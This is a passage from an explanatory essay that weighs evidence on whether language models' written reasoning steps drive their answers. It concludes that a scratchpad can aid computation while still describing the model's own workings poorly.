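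Several results support them. The smaller models that Wei and colleagues tested wrote fluent steps that made no sense. DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning about exam questions after a probe could already read its choice. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution to an easy puzzle early and then explored wrong ones. In the running totals, earlier errors made later ones more likely. This also looks like imitation, and Sinha and colleagues suspect that it comes from training models to continue whatever text they see.

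Other results show that written steps often help models reach the right answer, and nothing above contradicts this. Erasing the scratchpads of open reasoning models removed much of their accuracy on competition mathematics, and small transformers could track longer lists of cup moves when they wrote down the cups' order after each move. Changing how Gemini 2.5 Flash lays out a multiplication changes how often it gets the product right, which suggests that the layout affects the calculation.

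A model that imitates worked steps can also be using them to compute the answer. A pupil can copy the layout of long multiplication without understanding why it works, and still get correct products by following it. Nye and colleagues trained models to imitate the steps of worked sums, and the larger models could then apply those steps to longer sums than any in their training.

The objection is still right that the text shouldn't be read as a person's train of thought. A model can write down a total in one pass and use it in the next, even if the sentences around it are wrong about how the model got it. So a model may need its scratchpad to multiply, as a person needs paper, and still explain its own workings poorly there.
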